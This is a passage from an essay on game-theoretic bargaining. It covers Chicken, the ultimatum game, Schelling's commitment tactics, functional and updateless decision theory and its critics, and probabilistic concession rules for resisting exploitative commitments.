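Obstinate agents who demand exactly half can prevent this. Suppose they make up a fraction *f* of the population, the rest are responsive, and everyone gets half. A newcomer who demands the whole pie gets all of it from responsive opponents and nothing from obstinate ones, for an average of 1 − *f*. If *f* is above one half, the newcomer gets less than everyone else. Ellingsen found that when the size of the pie is certain, evolution favors agents who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an equal split. When the size is uncertain enough, flexibility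 has some value and responsive agents survive. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995) notes that flexibility attracts greediness, so some conflict is then possible.

The equal split can still break down. While everybody gets half, responsive agents earn as much as obstinate agents who demand half, so their numbers can drift upward. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 agents who copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. With only obstinate strategies available, the equal split appeared quickly and lasted. When agents could also be responsive, it broke down repeatedly. In one run, many agents became responsive shortly before period 20,000. Around period 23,000, a few agents happened to start demanding the whole pie, and they did so well that others copied them until both the responsive agents and those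 who demanded half had disappeared. Nearly every meeting then ended in disagreement, and the equal split took almost 10,000 periods to return.

The damage depended on the settings. In one comparison, the average payoff was 0.46 when agents could copy the most successful member of the whole population, and 0.297 when each could see only five others. Breakdowns occurred in both cases. An agent that makes the best reply therefore harms its neighbors as well as itself, because the greedy agents it rewards go on to bargain with everyone else.

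### What such an agent can do in advance

An agent that always makes the best reply can't choose a worse one when the time comes, but it can act beforehand to change which reply will be best or to make the opponent's move pointless. The table covers the main ways of doing this, most of which come from Schelling, for cases where the agent acts before the opponent does and the opponent knows what the agent has done.

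| Remedy | Against a threat | Against a thrown-away wheel | Against a grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing first | Works | Works | Only as a threat to fight for the prize |
| Acting before the threat | Works | Only by clearing the road first | Only by taking the prize first |
| Reputation | Works if refusing is cheap enough | Works if crashing is cheap enough | Works if pursuit is cheap enough |
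| Delegation | Works | Works | Works if the delegate will pursue |
| Sharing the risk | Works | Works | Works if it makes pursuit cheap |
| Being out of reach | Works | Works | Does not work |

If B throws away its steering wheel first, A has to swerve. This protects B by making B the exploiter, but it ends in a crash if A does the same at the same moment. In the model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), incompatible commitments destroy whatever the two sides had to divide in that period. B could make a more limited commitment, to follow the coin unless A throws away the wheel, but B would need a device that can do this. Schelling finds it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. An agent that needs such a device is also odd, because it would pay to be bound before the encounter and, if A threw the wheel away regardless,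 pay again to be released. Arbital points out that economists usually treat such reversals as a sign of irrationality.

Schelling's preferred defense against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone has threatened. A police officer who writes the license number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer be talked out of it. Many universities protect their teachers similarly by barring them from changing a grade once it is on record. If the whole act takes too long, the agent can hurry through a first stage that commits it to the rest, as when an army sends ahead a force too small to win but too conspicuous to withdraw. The defense does not work for acts that are never finished, such as a shopkeeper's refusal to pay for protection, which he has to repeat the next week.

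Reputation can make refusal the best reply if it changes enough later encounters. If A has thrown away the wheel and B goes straight, B loses 99 more than by swerving. Each later opponent who keeps the wheel as a result gives B the coin's 2 instead of −1, a gain of 3. Going straight is therefore worthwhile only if more than 33 later opponents keep the wheel because of it, and if B can still drive after the crash. In the ultimatum game, refusing $1 costs only $1, so a single later proposer who offers an even split as a result, giving the responder $4 more, is enough to make up for it. Reputation therefore protects an agent less well when refusal is disastrous than when it leads to a small loss.

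It also depends on other parties seeing the outcome. Schelling describes a union that deals with many employers bargaining with a company that has only one plant and one union. The union can say that a concession here would hurt it in its other negotiations, and the company cannot convincingly say the same. If the terms stay secret, the union loses this advantage.

A further difficulty is that if both sides know how many meetings there will be, backward induction implies that B swerves in every one. B has no reputation left to protect in the last meeting, so B swerves. B's conduct in the second-to-last meeting therefore cannot affect the last one, so B swerves there too, and so on back to the first. But this argument is less convincing than the one about a single meeting. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue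 while a pot of money grows, over as many as 100 rounds. Whoever stops gets £2 more than the other. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once and take £2, although each could get about £100 by going on to the end. Almost nobody stops at once. The textbook points out that a player who continues has just done something that, by this argument, a rational player would never do. The other player then has little reason to expect that player to stop next time.

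In the same way, if B crashes in the first of ten meetings, opponents have a reason to doubt that B always makes the best reply. Economists often build such a doubt into their models from the start. Sanktjohanser describes a standard bargaining model in which each side has a small chance of being a type that makes a fixed demand and never accepts less. An ordinary player can then gain by imitating that type. Imitation does not help B if opponents are certain that B is an ordinary player.

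Delegation protects an agent by handing the decision to someone who will not give way. Suppose two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's delegates may discuss only cheese and automobiles, the threat has to wait. An insurance company can also threaten to sue more convincingly than the motorist it represents, because it has a reputation to maintain with other potential claimants. Delegation fails if the opponent can bypass the delegate and deal with someone who has the power to concede. Even when it succeeds, the delegate may be too rigid to accept a good offer.

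B can share the risk by arranging for others to bear most of the loss from a crash. B loses 1 by swerving and 100 by crashing, so insurance changes B's best reply only if it covers more than 99 of the 100. If it covers half, B still prefers −1 to −50 and swerves. Schelling suggests, not quite seriously, that right of way belongs to the first driver who is fully and visibly insured, since no company would then insure the second. More practically, unions that pool their strike funds each have less reason to avoid a strike. However, sharing the losses does not eliminate them, and some, such as the driver's life, cannot be passed on.

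The last remedy in the table is to be unreachable by messages. Schelling mentions a perhaps impractical law that would immediately confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper has nobody to ask for a ransom. The opponent has to know that the agent is unreachable. If A wrongly believes that B is watching, A will throw away the wheel, and B may drive into A. An unreachable agent also misses warnings it would have wanted to hear.

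All of these defenses have to be in place before the other side commits itself, and Schelling says the same about showing disbelief or stubbornness. Stubbornness shown afterward can't deter the commitment, and the agent can then decide only whether the harm occurs.

Obstinacy is also hard to fake. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Governments may have tried to fake obstinacy. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repeats rumors that the CIA leaked false stories that the American president was an alcoholic, and that the KGB falsified medical reports suggesting that Leonid Brezhnev was senile. Real obstinacy is more convincing, but if the opponent is not persuaded and commits anyway, both sides lose. An agent that always makes the best reply is not obstinate. If B is such an agent, B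 can announce at the starting line that it never swerves for a driver without a wheel, but if A knows how B makes decisions, A will ignore the announcement and throw the wheel out of the window.

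## Choosing a policy before the commitment is seen

B's announcement fails because A knows that B will choose again once the wheel is gone. To be believed, B has to decide differently. It can work out which policy would have looked best before A did anything, and follow that policy instead of choosing the best act in the current situation. This is called updateless choice because the agent picks its policy without updating on what it has since seen.

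### Six policies for the second driver

A either keeps the wheel or throws it away, and B's policy has to cover both cases. If A throws it away, B can swerve or go straight. If A keeps it, B can do either of those or offer to toss the coin. Suppose A knows B's policy, makes the best reply to it, and accepts the toss when B offers it.

| If A keeps the wheel, B | If A throws it away, B | A gets by keeping it | A gets by throwing it away | So A | B gets |
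|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tosses the coin | swerves | 2 | 5 | throws it away | −1 |
| tosses the coin | goes straight | 2 | −100 | keeps it | 2 |
| goes straight | swerves | −1 | 5 | throws it away | −1 |
| goes straight | goes straight | −1 | −100 | keeps it | 5 |
| swerves | swerves | 5 | 5 | does either | −1 |
| swerves | goes straight | 5 | −100 | keeps it | −1 |

In the first row, B always makes the best reply to a missing steering wheel. The second row shows the policy that subgame perfection rules out, which raises B's payoff from −1 to 2.

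The fourth row, in which B goes straight whatever happens, gives B an even higher payoff. But a driver with that policy is like the rock with "$9" painted on it, and exploits A just as A was going to exploit B. Choosing whole policies therefore does not by itself produce a fair result, and if A reasons the same way, the drivers crash. To settle on the second row, B needs a view about the fair payoff, which here is the 2 that each driver expects from the coin.

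In general, an agent that chooses this way gives a policy π the value

V(π) = Σ P(*x*, if the agent has policy π) × U(π(*x*), *x*)

where *x* runs over everything the agent might observe, π(*x*) is what the policy prescribes after observing *x*, and U is the payoff from doing that in that situation. If the policy has no effect on how likely each observation is, the agent can maximize each term of the sum separately, which means making the best reply to whatever it sees. Falling boulders are like this. Choosing a policy differs from choosing an act only when the policy affects what the agent is likely to see, and a responsive opponent creates exactly that connection. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an agent choosing among policies gives nothing up, because "make the best reply to every observation" is one of the policies it can choose.

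Some opponents are not responsive. Suppose that a fraction *u* of them throw away the wheel whatever B would do, and the rest behave as in the table. With the coin as the fair payoff, B then expects

- from swerving when the wheel is gone: −1
- from going straight when the wheel is gone: 2(1 − *u*) − 100*u* = 2 − 102*u*

Going straight is better only if *u* is below 3/102, or 1 in 34. The same ratio applied to reputation, where a crash was worthwhile only if it won over more than 33 later opponents.

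Mistakes by responsive opponents matter in the same way. Suppose every A is responsive but predicts B's reaction correctly only with probability *q*. A B who goes straight expects 2*q* − 100(1 − *q*), and a B who swerves expects −*q* + 2(1 − *q*), since some opponents will wrongly expect it to go straight. Going straight is better if *q* is above about 97.1%. If B's payoff from a crash were −3 instead of −100, *q* would only need to be above 62.5%.

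B usually has to guess these numbers. A driver who thinks 1% of opponents are unresponsive will choose to refuse, and one who thinks 5% are unresponsive will choose to swerve, even though both reason the same way. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues more generally that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can settle when the agent should let its choices depend on what others do. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs may therefore choose policies that clash.

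### Deciding as if already committed

Soares and Fallenstein trace updateless decision theory to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, and name the philosopher David Gauthier as a forerunner. In their example, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a stock-trading program at least $150 million each, unless the program pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher can read the program's code and will release the virus only if confident of payment. A program that decides what to do after the release will pay, so the researcher releases the virus. If the program instead chooses a policy, it refuses to pay, and the researcher, predicting this, does not release the virus. The refusing program acts as if it cannot tell whether it is seeing a real virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

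Dai's theory has a second part. The agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm, wherever anyone runs that algorithm, and not just the movement of its own body. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, build a theory around this idea. An agent that follows it asks "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The formal rules differ as follows, with *V* standing for the payoff and *x* for what the agent has observed:

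- causal: choose the *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), *x*)
- functional: choose the *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

Here "do" means setting something to a value and working out what else changes as a result. A causal agent varies its own act and holds fixed everything that the act does not cause, including what it has seen. A functional agent varies what its procedure outputs when given the observation *x*. It uses the observation only to determine which output to vary. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent varies its whole policy, but they set it out for single acts to keep the explanation simple.)

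Suppose that B follows the functional rule and sees A's wheel lying on the road.

1. B supposes that its procedure, given this sight, outputs "swerve". A worked through the same procedure beforehand, so A expected B to swerve and threw the wheel away. B gets −1.
2. B supposes that its procedure outputs "go straight". A then expected a crash and kept the wheel, and the coin gives B an average of 2.
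3. Since 2 is more than −1, B goes straight.

In the second step, B sees the wheel on the road but imagines the road without it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They compare B's decision and A's forecast of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stays the same.

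B reaches this decision without an earlier commitment. It doesn't need a commitment device or to have foreseen meeting A, because it acts as it would have committed to act.

The argument requires A's move to depend on B's procedure. A could have read B's code, reasoned about what someone like B would do, or learned how B behaves. A correlation is not enough. If A throws away the wheel whenever the other car is red, because drivers of red cars have usually swerved, then B's output has no effect on A's move, so a functional B in a red car swerves.

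A's prediction does not have to be perfect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the blackmailer's machine, each side loses $1,000,000 if the machine publishes the secret, and stopping it costs the victim $1,000. If there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly targets someone who will refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so a functional agent refuses. Above 0.1%, it pays. The agent follows these averages even when it is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

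### Is it rational to crash?

Suppose that A, who usually reads other drivers well, misreads B and throws the steering wheel away. B has adopted, for good reasons, a policy of refusing to swerve. If B follows the policy now, the two will crash, and no later opponent will hear about it.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reviews what philosophers had already argued about a nuclear version of this case. Gregory Kavka imagined a superpower that cares only about keeping total harm low and can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate. Forming that intention would probably prevent the attack and so do a great deal of good, but if the attack came anyway, retaliating would only add to the deaths.

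Gauthier held that an act is rational because the intention behind it was rational. If it was rational for B to adopt the policy, and nothing has happened that B did not allow for, then it is rational for B to go straight. B already considered the chance of a crash when it chose the policy, so considering it again now would count it twice.

Mark Vorobej replied that Gauthier's own standard counts against him. The best disposition to have is retaliatory before the attack but peaceful after it, so an agent that acts on the best disposition should switch. MacIntosh agrees that there is no double counting, because the circumstances have changed. B's policy might still have deterred A when B chose it, but now it cannot. Having become the kind of driver who sticks to old policies doesn't help B, since that is no longer the best kind of driver to be either.

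An updateless agent avoids this regress because it always judges policies from the same starting point, even after it sees that the wheel is gone. But this shifts the disagreement without settling it, since Gauthier's critics can ask why B should care how things looked from a point that has passed.

Kavka thought B's rationality is flawed whatever B does. If B does not intend to refuse, it invites the commitment. If it does intend to refuse, it intends something irrational, and a rational agent would have to acquire such an intention by some means other than deciding to have it.

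Derek Parfit reached a clearer verdict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a man on a desert island is enslaved by a neighbor who has a bomb that would kill them both and who always carries out threats. The man makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, and the neighbor can see the change. Later the neighbor forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the man hands over a coconut. The man refuses, and both die. Parfit says the man was rational to change himself, because doing so would almost certainly end his slavery, but irrational to refuse, because he knew that refusing would be a disaster for him and would benefit nobody.

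Parfit and Gauthier would both have advised B to adopt the policy of refusing to swerve. They disagree about whether B is now making a fatal mistake by following it, as Parfit's view implies. If B has really adopted the policy, B crashes whichever of them is right.

The dispute matters in practice if B is still deliberating and will act on its own opinion about what is rational. In that case, if B agrees with Parfit, it swerves, and A can foresee this. Parfit assumed that the man on the island had to make himself believe, falsely, that ignoring threats is always rational. So a designer who agrees with Parfit has to give the agent either a false belief or a mechanism that overrides its true beliefs. If Gauthier is right, the agent can refuse to swerve even though it understands its situation perfectly.

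MacIntosh suggests a third possibility: changing what the agent wants. If coming to prefer retaliation serves the superpower's present aims, then it is rational for the superpower to acquire that preference, and when it later retaliates, it is simply doing what it prefers.

### Schwarz's case against functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his main example, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never face anything like this again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that this argument will not convince anyone on the other side,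 because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

The $1 price makes the example vivid but also weakens it. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly targets a refuser less than one time in a million. A functional agent would therefore pay any ordinary blackmailer the dollar.

The online essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* restates a case by the philosopher William MacAskill that rules out this escape. (LessWrong is a web forum where much of this work first appeared.) The last person in the universe has to take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will spray glitter over the house, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if a predictor, now long dead, expected the person to take it, and otherwise contains a bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion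 trillion times. The person can see that the left-hand box contains a bomb, but a functional agent takes it anyway and burns to death.

This policy looks sensible before the prediction, because it avoids hours of cleaning at far less risk than driving across town, but it looks absurd once the bomb is in view. B's crash has the same structure, except that it is more likely to happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares often say that agents who follow functional decision theory do better than those who follow causal decision theory. Schwarz replies that among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Functional agents come out ahead only if the comparison also counts the blackmail they avoid. Schwarz accepts that this broader comparison matters to an engineer choosing a rule for an agent that has to do well over its lifetime. He also accepts that purely selfish agents might do better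 in our world by following functional decision theory, though he doesn't think this makes refusing to pay rational. Someone designing an agent that commitments cannot exploit faces the engineer's choice, and there Schwarz grants much of the case for functional decision theory.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. Children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children and is miserable. A commenter replied that the theory still helps by making such people more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful sense in which they do better. The case is a problem for an agent that takes responsibility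 for everyone who uses its theory, but not for B if B considers only how its own policy affects A, which is all that the comparison of six policies requires.

Schwarz's technical objection is that nobody has explained how to carry out the functional rule. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent that imagines a different output is imagining that a mathematical truth is false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, including that the box contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. If B supposes that it would go straight here, should it also suppose that it would behave differently in some unrelated dilemma?

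Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the theory's main open problem, but reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose instead that it is the kind of agent that goes straight, since such agents could certainly exist. That supposition seems to be enough for a driver choosing a policy in advance.

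Like MacIntosh, Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride refuses blackmail because it would sooner suffer than submit. In Chicken, B's pride would have to lower its payoff from swerving for a driver without a steering wheel by more than 99. This works if A can see that B is proud, and it requires no new theory of choice. But the pride has to be selective. If B hates swerving for anything that cannot stop, it will drive into boulders, and if it hates swerving for any driver without a wheel, it will crash into the unresponsive ones no matter how common they are. To get this right, the designer has to work out when B does better by refusing, which an updateless agent calculates for itself.

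### Committing in advance

A causal agent can see that it would do better as a refuser, and it will bind itself to refuse before A decides if it can. It may therefore not need a new decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory along these lines. In their example, Satan offers Eve an endless series of smaller and smaller pieces of an apple in the Garden of Eden. Each piece is worth having, whatever she does about the others, but she will be expelled if she takes infinitely many. If she chooses piece by piece, she takes them all. She could avoid expulsion by binding herself to stop somewhere, so they blamed her inability to bind herself and not her decision rule.

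Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defense and shows that it would not save the causal agent anyway. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she expects the agent not to take a second box containing $1,000. If she made her prediction before the agent was born, nothing the agent does can cause her to have predicted differently. Even a causal agent that can bind itself therefore sees no reason to do so, and it takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

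Soares and Fallenstein construct a similar blackmail case. The researcher has a copy of the trading program's original code and knows that the program can still rewrite itself before he or she decides whether to release the virus. The program should rewrite itself to refuse. But a causal program reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy, which rewriting itself cannot affect. If that copy would pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a program that can no longer pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So it leaves itself as it is. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change.

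In Chicken, this would happen if A had obtained B's design last year and B could install a device at the starting line that made it refuse to swerve. If B reasons causally, it declines the device, and A can predict this from the design.

For most people the gap is small. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* points out that hardly anyone has had another party predict their earlier self in enough detail for it to matter, so someone who resolves today to refuse to give in to exploitative commitments is protected against nearly everyone they will meet. The gap is larger for software, since others can keep and study old copies of it.

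### Calling it a theory of commitment

The same essay proposes a compromise in which decision theorists go on studying which choices are rational, and functional decision theory belongs to a separate subject, "commitment theory", which studies how people should bind their future selves to be irrational. The central idea of commitment theory is a "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it refuses to pay the blackmailer and takes the box with the bomb. They can call the choice irrational and still make it out of loyalty to their earlier self. The essay compares this to getting up early because you decided to the evening before. The author prefers the functional view and presents commitment theory as a way for others to accept that view's advice without its claims about imagining different pasts.

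This is close to Parfit's position, turned into a research program. It makes the advice easier to accept, but the essay acknowledges that whether a person facing a bomb could keep such a commitment is a question for psychology. Dai objects to giving up the word "rational" so early and would rather keep looking for an account on which agents should always do what is rational.

The great commitment also leaves a driver's policy largely open until someone specifies what would have been good to commit to. If A always makes the best reply, B does best by committing to go straight whatever A does, but if A never swerves, B does best by committing to swerve.

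### Opponents that no procedure can beat

The proof about the rock with "$9" painted on it showed that every agent does worse than some alternative against some opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory can do best in every problem, since somebody could always reward people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet and punish everyone else. They claim only that functional decision theory matches or beats its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. An opponent that responds only to its prediction of whether B will swerve is fair, but one that scans B's code and punishes B for using a certain theory is not.

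They have not managed to define fairness precisely. In one of their examples, the rules punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular functional agent. That agent always loses and others may win, although the rules refer only to actions. Schwarz adds that theories differ on what an outcome "depends on". A causal theorist will say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on what is already in the box, and so will not count the problem as fair. Schwarz sees no neutral definition under which functional agents always do best.

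The proof about the rock led to a similar dispute. Defenders of logical decision theory, which includes the functional and updateless theories, said that the proof relies on an unfair opponent. If an agent takes $1 when it meets a natural rock but refuses a person who imitates one, then the other side's payoff depends on what it is as well as on the number it names. The essay's author replied that playing against a copy of oneself is a reasonable problem, and that a theory of choice should not exclude games against the agents it recommends. He compared such an exclusion to calling the hare the best racer in a contest open only to tortoises.

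Both sides have a point. An agent that considers why the other driver has no wheel treats two drivers differently even when both do the same thing on the road. This is deliberate, because it removes the reward for imitating a rock. But it also makes the agent an unfair opponent by this definition, so a claim about fair problems does not cover how two such agents will do against each other. The defenders are still right about the practical choice, because replacing such an agent with a rock is unlikely to win $9 when opponents of this kind take into account who made the rock.

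### The missing derivation

Dai does not think that updateless decision theory, or anything else, yet yields the response to commitments that its supporters want. Yudkowsky had said that he would accept an excessive demand in the ultimatum game just rarely enough that the proposer would not gain by making it. Dai answered that he did not know how to turn this into a general rule, even one as informal as his own early descriptions of updateless theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. He thought the solution might be messy, with everyone using whatever tricks they could to commit quickly and well. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he could not solve, and said that he had been describing properties a solution should have and had no derivation from first principles.

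A derivation has the same problem as the great commitment, because the best policy depends on what B assumes about A. Maximizing over policies leads to the coin only after B has ruled out taking more than a fair payoff, and the theory doesn't require B to rule that out. If A is also choosing a policy, B can't just look up which assumption is right. As DiGiovanni (2023) notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, updateless agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's.

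In the same discussion, another participant suggested doing without a derivation. The designer could add a constraint against being exploited to an ordinary agent that maximizes expected payoff. To enforce the constraint, a component would judge in each situation whether giving way would count as exploitation. The agent would then be only as safe as that component, and an opponent who could simulate the agent might search for a demand that the component fails to recognize as exploitation.

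*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) addresses some of Schwarz's complaints about vagueness. It represents agents, their beliefs and their possible acts in a single system of causal equations, and measures a decision theory by what would happen if an outside intervention made a whole population follow it. By that measure, and under certain assumptions, the best theory is a new one in which agents maximize their own estimate of how each act would turn out for them personally. This makes the dispute over which agents "do better" more precise. But the paper's only worked cases are Newcomb's problem and one about smoking and cancer, neither of which involves an opponent who stands to gain by committing first. A designer using this framework for Chicken would still have to tell B what counts as a fair payoff and how many drivers throw away their wheels regardless.

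## Setting how often to give way

B can make A keep the wheel by always going straight when A has removed it, but B then loses 100 each time an opponent commits anyway. To deter A, B only has to crash often enough that committing leaves A slightly worse off than the coin toss would.

### The concession probability

Call the other side's fair payoff *F*, its payoff when the agent gives way *W*, and its payoff when the agent refuses *C*. If the agent gives way with probability *p*, the other side expects *pW* + (1 − *p*)*C* from committing. This is less than *F* as long as

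*p* < (*F* − *C*)/(*W* − *C*)

so the agent should give way with a probability just below the fraction on the right. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers $4 out of $10. The proposer gets $6 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise, and an even split would have brought $5. The limit is (5 − 0)/(6 − 0), or 5/6. A responder who accepts slightly less often than that still gets $4 most of the time, while the proposer averages slightly less than $5.

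Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the rule in two steps. He started with deals that involve no chance, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, but each is tempted to betray. Each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always betray. An opponent who will cooperate in only three rounds proposes 9 for the agent and 14 for itself, and the agent should refuse. A deal of 10 for the agent and 11 for the opponent is acceptable, because the opponent gets less than the 12 it would have gotten by being fair. Yudkowsky later added random refusals, which create deals of this kind in games that do not otherwise contain them. Mikhail Samin then extended the rule to threats and commitments, including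 the version of Chicken used here.

The probability has to be strictly below the limit. At exactly 5/6, the proposer averages $5 whether the offer is $4 or $5, and a reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that some opponents will break such a tie in whatever way hurts the agent most. The margin should also grow as the offer gets worse, because otherwise a proposer who has decided to be unfair has no reason to stop at $4. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which turns the 2013 principle into a formal bargaining procedure, includes an example where a player gets 0.1 less for each unit by which the other player falls short of a fair payoff. At the same rate, the proposer's average drops by 10 cents for each dollar the offer falls short of $5, which gives these figures.

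| Offer | Limit on acceptance | Acceptance with the margin | Proposer averages | Responder averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83.3% | 81.7% | $4.90 | $3.27 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 68.6% | $4.80 | $2.06 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 58.8% | $4.70 | $1.18 |
| $1 | 55.6% | 51.1% | $4.60 | $0.51 |

A responder who rejected everything below $5 would get nothing from any of these offers. The rule also protects proposers. Against a responder who insists on $9, a proposer should give in less than 5/9 of the time. Giving in 55% of the time leaves that responder with an average of $4.95, so responders no longer gain by imitating the rock with "$9" painted on it.

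A responder could try to get more than half by using a steeper curve. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online essay about using the rule at work, suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. Another pointed out that the proposer's best offer would then be two thirds of the money. The responder would accept that offer only four times in nine and average about $2.96.

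### Always, never or usually

In Chicken, A gets 5 if B swerves, −100 if B does not, and 2 from the coin. The limit is 102/105, or about 97.1%. If B swerves 97% of the time, then

- A expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85
- B expects 0.97 × (−1) − 0.03 × 100 = −3.97

A would have done better with the coin, so A has not exploited B. But B is much worse off than if A had kept the wheel.

Suppose again that a share *u* of opponents throw away the wheel whatever B does, and that the rest accept the coin toss unless committing pays better. On average, B gets

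- −1 by always swerving, since every opponent then gains by committing
- 2 − 102*u* by never swerving, as before
- 2(1 − *u*) − 3.97*u* = 2 − 5.97*u* by swerving 97% of the time

Never swerving beats always swerving only if *u* is below about 3%, while the 97% rule beats always swerving if *u* is below about 50%. If *u* is the same under both rules and above zero, the 97% rule also beats never swerving. The 97% rule also reduces the harm from opponents who misread B. Suppose every opponent is responsive and judges correctly with probability *q* whether committing will benefit them. B then expects 2*q* − 3.97(1 − *q*) from the 97% rule. B expects −*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from always swerving, because an opponent who wrongly judges that committing won't benefit them keeps the wheel and tosses the coin. The 97% rule is better than always swerving if *q* is above about two thirds, whereas never swerving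 needed a *q* above about 97.1%.

Swerving 98% or 99% of the time makes no sense for B. At those rates an opponent gains by committing, so every opponent commits, and B still crashes occasionally. B should either stay below the limit or always swerve.

The weak point of this comparison is its assumption that *u* stays the same whichever rule B adopts. DiGiovanni argues that opponents may not choose their policy in response to B's. B won't let its policy depend on A's demands, because A could then exploit it, and A can reason the same way about B. A may then commit based on what drivers are generally like, without looking at B. Suppose some drivers always swerve, the rest follow B's rule, and A cannot tell them apart. The last column below shows how common the drivers who always swerve must be for A to gain by committing.

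| B swerves | A gets by committing | B gets when A commits | B beats always swerving if *u* is below | A gains by committing blindly if drivers who always swerve make up more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 | 50% | 5% |
| 90% of the time | −5.5 | −10.9 | 23% | 71% |
| half the time | −47.5 | −50.5 | 6% | 94% |
| never | −100 | −100 | 3% | 97% |

Against the 97% rule, A loses only 0.15 by committing, so a few pushovers elsewhere on the road are enough to make committing worthwhile. B does better with flat refusal if the 97% rule brings it more than 17 times as many committed opponents as refusal would. Where opponents commit without checking whom they face, the 90% rule looks like a sensible compromise. B loses about 7 more per committed opponent than under the 97% rule, but blind commitment is then worthwhile only if most other drivers are pushovers. Where opponents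 check first, B can stay close to the limit.

### When the limit is wrong

B has to know A's payoffs to set the limit. Suppose A really values winning at 10. The coin then gives A an average of 4.5, but committing against the 97% rule gives A 0.97 × 10 − 3 = 6.7, so the rule rewards the commitment it was supposed to discourage. The correct limit is 104.5/110, or 95%.

B also has to be right about what A gets by keeping the wheel. If the drivers cannot toss a coin and would instead randomize as in the mixed equilibrium, A expects about −0.05 without a commitment, and the limit on how often B can give way falls to 99.95/105, about 95.2%. A would then commit to get 1.85 instead. So *F* has to be a payoff that B actually delivers to opponents who do not commit, not just one that B thinks they deserve.

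If A does at least as well from a refusal as from a fair agreement, no concession probability will deter A. Hostage-taking can be like this. Many governments promise never to concede to hostage takers, and Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself to such a policy. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list what the policy needs in order to work:

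- The attackers believe the pledge.
- The government knows beforehand what refusing will cost.
- The attackers gain only if the government concedes.
- Security is good enough to stop attackers from seizing hostages in the first place.

They consider all four doubtful in practice. A group that values publicity or martyrdom may gain from an attack even when the government refuses. If a refused attack is worth more to the group than staying at home, which is worth 0, then *F* − *C* is negative, and so is the limit. Governments have also found particular hostages too valuable to abandon. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren taken at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration exchanged arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986.

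B can look for two signs that its limit is too high. The first is that commitments become rarer after B lowers the probability of giving way, say from 97% to 94%, and opponents learn of the change. That would mean some drivers were committing because the old probability made it worthwhile. If the rule is working, most drivers who still commit would do so anyway, so the change should not affect their number much. The second sign is that the committed drivers are mainly those with the most to gain from winning. B needs many meetings to see either pattern, and it may not get them, because at 94% it crashes in 6% of its meetings with committed drivers.

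### When the agent does not know the other side's payoffs

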